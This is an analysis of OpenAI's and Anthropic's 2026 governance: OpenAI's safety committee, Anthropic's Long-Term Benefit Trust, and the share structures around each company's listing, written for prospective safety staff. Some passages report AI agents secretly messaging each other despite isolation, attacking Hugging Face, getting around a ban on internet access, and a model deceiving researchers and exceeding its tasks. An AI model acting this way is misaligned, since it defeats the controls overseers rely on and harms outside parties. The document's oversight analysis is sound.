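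Not For Private Gain (2026) counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are also customers. The memorandum requires most of the commercial board to be independent, but lets that board judge who qualifies. Some of these ties should worry a candidate more than others. A bank that uses OpenAI's models would suffer from an unsafe one and could easily wait a month for a better one. An investor in OpenAI's suppliers has a more direct interest in OpenAI's growth.

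Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees as an observer, and must receive the information its directors regularly get. This access makes the overseers more likely to learn of a problem in time, which is the first of the four conditions.

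The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to appoint a second director who sits only on its own board, and Paul Christiano filled that seat in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He also joined the committee and observes the commercial board without a vote. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as prepared "to challenge prevailing assumptions". Few people are better qualified to notice a weak safety argument, and he has taken the risk of catastrophe seriously for years, so his appointment improves both the committee's understanding and its willingness to act.

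On the full Foundation board, however, Christiano and Kolter have two of eleven votes, if nobody else has joined or left since early September, and both serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, though the company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. At Musk's trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, but the description is odd coming from the chair of both boards, because the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

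### Who decided what in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power also comes from the trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when, or why. Some or all of the delays may have come before the restructuring. A delay that nobody resists may also have mattered little to the company, so the testimony is better evidence of a working routine than of what would happen in a serious conflict.

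The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives a much worse impression. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during testing, but had been exchanging messages since 12 May. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

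As far as outsiders know, staff and management made all of these decisions. The available sources don't show whether they told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether it had a say in resuming the tests. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Managers can hardly report a danger they haven't recognised, and a few part-time directors were unlikely to find it themselves. The incident also happened before any release, and the committee's best-known power is to halt releases. Its approval right covers safety practices in developing models, so it could probably also stop a test or a training run, but this can't be confirmed without the contract, which is unpublished.

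OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in the meantime OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Research executives explained the slowdown to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. None of these accounts mentions a decision by the committee or the Foundation.

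The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent without permission to use the internet found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the decision to "the company" and quotes Micah Carroll, one of OpenAI's safety leads. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a company statement that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. Again, no source reports whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or was only told about it.

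The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In testing, it deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 28 September 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

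Shelving a flagship model weeks before its release is a sacrifice that signals commitment, and 80,000 Hours tells candidates to look for signs of that kind. It also suggests that OpenAI can withstand a delay and that its staff will accept one, which matters to whether a future committee decision would hold. But it is evidence about management's judgement in the autumn of 2026, when lawmakers and the press were watching closely after the break-in. Managers may have acted because they expected the committee to object, or the committee may have had nothing to do with it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what the committee decided in each case.

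OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If the committee received those documents, it could check them before a run went ahead instead of relying on someone to raise the alarm. A candidate for a safety role could ask in an interview whether the committee receives them, and whether staff can take a concern directly to Kolter or Christiano.

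### The share listing

Musk's defeat at trial left the restructuring in place, but a share listing could affect it next. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't by itself remove the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because only the Foundation's board can give up its special shares. But most of that board's members would also be running the company that wants to sell stock, and new investors might well ask for concessions. Not For Private Gain want OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will both survive. Until it does, anyone joining OpenAI now should allow for the structure changing again before their stock vests.

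## What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's governance has already gone through a public listing, in November 2026, while OpenAI's still faces one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) kept its main power, to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the listing also gave the co-founders a new power and employees a small one, and both affect how much the Trust's power matters.

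The Trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They hold no equity in Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors. The Trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which exists to let it choose directors. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder matters.

### Power over directors, not over models

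According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they couldn't forbid the release. They could advise the board and, if that failed, replace some directors with people more likely to hold the model back, but the new directors would still make their own decisions.

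This is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week, but it could be effective for influencing the company over several years, since directors who can lose their seats have a reason to listen to the Trust.

It isn't clear that a release decision would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a written power to halt a release, so OpenAI's formal structure is stronger on this point.

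*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. Most likely, this means it can do so through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the charter in force before the listing, found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. That would give the trustees time to act through the board, but neither example is an ordinary product release.

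The trustees may have other ways to learn about risks. According to *The Filing*, a blog post, they receive regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. If so, outside reviewers could tell the trustees things that management had missed or played down. A candidate should confirm the post's account with Anthropic before relying on it.

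Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Both hold seats that the Trust fills.

### Counting the votes

Anthropic now has five classes of stock. When the company filed its prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) explained most of them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

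| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public shareholders and co-founders | The other 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

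The general votes decide who fills the three seats that the Trust doesn't control. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of those votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the seven co-founders who control it can fill all three seats. If no majority of the co-founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of co-founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days.

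So the basic count is four seats for the Trust and three for the founders. Two complications could turn that majority into something weaker.

The first concerns one of the Trust's four seats, which is reportedly "designated". On the reported terms, the board's nominating committee can put the Trust's choice for that seat to an employee vote, and can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without cause. The Trust would then securely hold three seats and the founders three, and employees could decide who fills the seventh. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states only that Class E stock votes on "certain limited matters", so a candidate would need to check the company's charter for the exact terms. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows AI companies, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule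 the Trust.

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts a company that someone else controls. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board, and that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore legally allows an executive to help decide whether to challenge the Trust's choice.

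A new employee at Anthropic might therefore have a vote in the rare dispute where employees' votes decide who controls the board. Under the reported terms, though, employees couldn't call that vote themselves, and it could only take a seat away from the Trust's preferred candidate. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees would have similar reasons to back theirs. The Trust would be more likely to win the vote if the dispute were about a model that Anthropic's safety researchers thought was dangerous.

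The second complication is an empty board seat. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three Trust-elected directors and three others. According to loops, the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trustees could have ended the even split by filling the seat, so their delay is hard to understand. A candidate should check whether all four of the Trust's seats are occupied and whether the tie-break survived the listing.

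### How the Trust could lose its power

The Trust's designers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Morley and colleagues called this arrangement a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. It is a sensible precaution against incompetent trustees, but it also lets investors overrule trustees who are doing their job if that becomes too expensive.

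Fortune (2026) called the failsafe a "kill switch" and reported that Fried and Reiter still consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. No shareholder vote can abolish the OpenAI Foundation, but Anthropic's investors may have less reason to fight their company's arrangement in ordinary cases because they know they can end it in an extreme one.

Before the listing, the reported threshold for abolishing the Trust was 85% of shareholder votes. If that still applies and the Class F votes count towards it, public shareholders could not reach 85% without the founders, because all the Class A stock carries only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They already hold many of these, because each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also votes the shares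 of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Investors who disliked a safety decision would therefore need the founders' support to abolish the Trust, and the founders would need the support of most other investors.

Morley and colleagues wrote that if the trustees fail to do their job, the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Most of these people would want a profitable release to go ahead. OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware give public officials a role that no one seems to have at Anthropic.

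The Trust should grow stronger as the founders leave. Class T stock has no expiry date, so once the Class F share disappears, the Trust will have more power over the board than any other single party. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for outside shareholders to take over the remaining seats quickly. This partly answers Fried's worry about less congenial successors, because the Trust is weakest against the present founders, whom safety-minded candidates tend to trust more than they would trust strangers.

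### What the Trust has done so far

Anthropic promised in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, with earlier seats depending on time and fundraising. Anthropic kept the promise of a majority but seems to have been slow with the earlier seats. One commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, was about 75% confident that an appointment that year had come late and that Anthropic announced it to head off criticism. Another thought the timing was probably a coincidence. The new director seemed to replace a departing one, which left the board with four members instead of the expected five.

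The Trust's appointees finally became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Narasimhan. Kreps resigned in May, less than seven weeks later, and the board was evenly split again. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this, and loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. But a majority that one resignation can remove for months gives little protection unless the trustees have a replacement ready.

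The trustees have changed even more. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, is the only one of the original five who remains. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

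Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure is the most troubling, because he left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees hold no equity so that they won't gain from the company's growth, but the prospect of a senior job there also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with management. There is no evidence that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. A rule barring trustees from working at Anthropic for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove the doubt, and a candidate could ask whether the trust agreement contains one.

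Decisions that the Trust changed are much harder to find. Anthropic made at least three major safety decisions in 2026. In February it rewrote its safety policy and weakened an earlier promise to stop training models that it couldn't make safe. In April it released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. There is no public account of the Trust bringing about the limited release or the delay, or resisting the weaker policy.

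The delay is still useful evidence about the company. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. Days after its shares began trading, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. But management seems to have made the decision, as with OpenAI's pauses that autumn.

Anthropic could probably afford a longer pause. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and an accompanying private share sale. Another $10 billion of financing from Google was still available on certain conditions. Rijo found that some of Google's money depends on revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a pause would forfeit that money. The larger constraint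 is the company's commitments for computing power, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would presumably still have to pay many of those bills during a pause.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, made the best-known case against the Trust in his 2024 piece *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust under terms Anthropic hadn't published, and that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict the Trust's choice of directors.

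The listing resolved a good part of this. Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so candidates can now read how shareholders might end the Trust. The prospectus also confirmed that the Trust elects a majority of the board, and the Class F share makes a revolt by outside investors much less likely, so "powerless" is too strong a word for the Trust. But Stein-Perlman's last point still holds, because the Trust has never publicly opposed the company's management or its investors.

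Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees are distinguished, and most would be an asset to any large company's board, but unlike Christiano, none of them made their name in AI alignment. A trustee who can't judge a technical safety argument has to rely on someone who can, and the experts who are easiest to consult work for Anthropic.

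This can be overstated. Stubbs should be able to follow a technical dispute. The forum writer spokeydoke pointed out that Bernanke has endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. And when the company has to choose between safety and a great deal of money, a central banker's experience of resisting pressure might be more useful than technical knowledge. Still, an alignment researcher would be a good choice for the Trust's empty seat, and whom the trustees pick will be some evidence of how they see their job.

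Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The co-founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen every new member since. This could preserve the founders' concern about AI risk for decades, but it could also mean that nobody joins the Trust who would seriously oppose the founders.

People who have joined or left Anthropic have said little in public that would settle this. When Leike and Schulman moved there from OpenAI, they talked about alignment research, not the Trust. Zachary Robinson, one of the original trustees, spoke about Anthropic's commitment to safety as he left, but in the company's own announcement of his successor. The trustees also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. Future editions would be a natural place for them to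 say when they had disagreed with management and what happened next.
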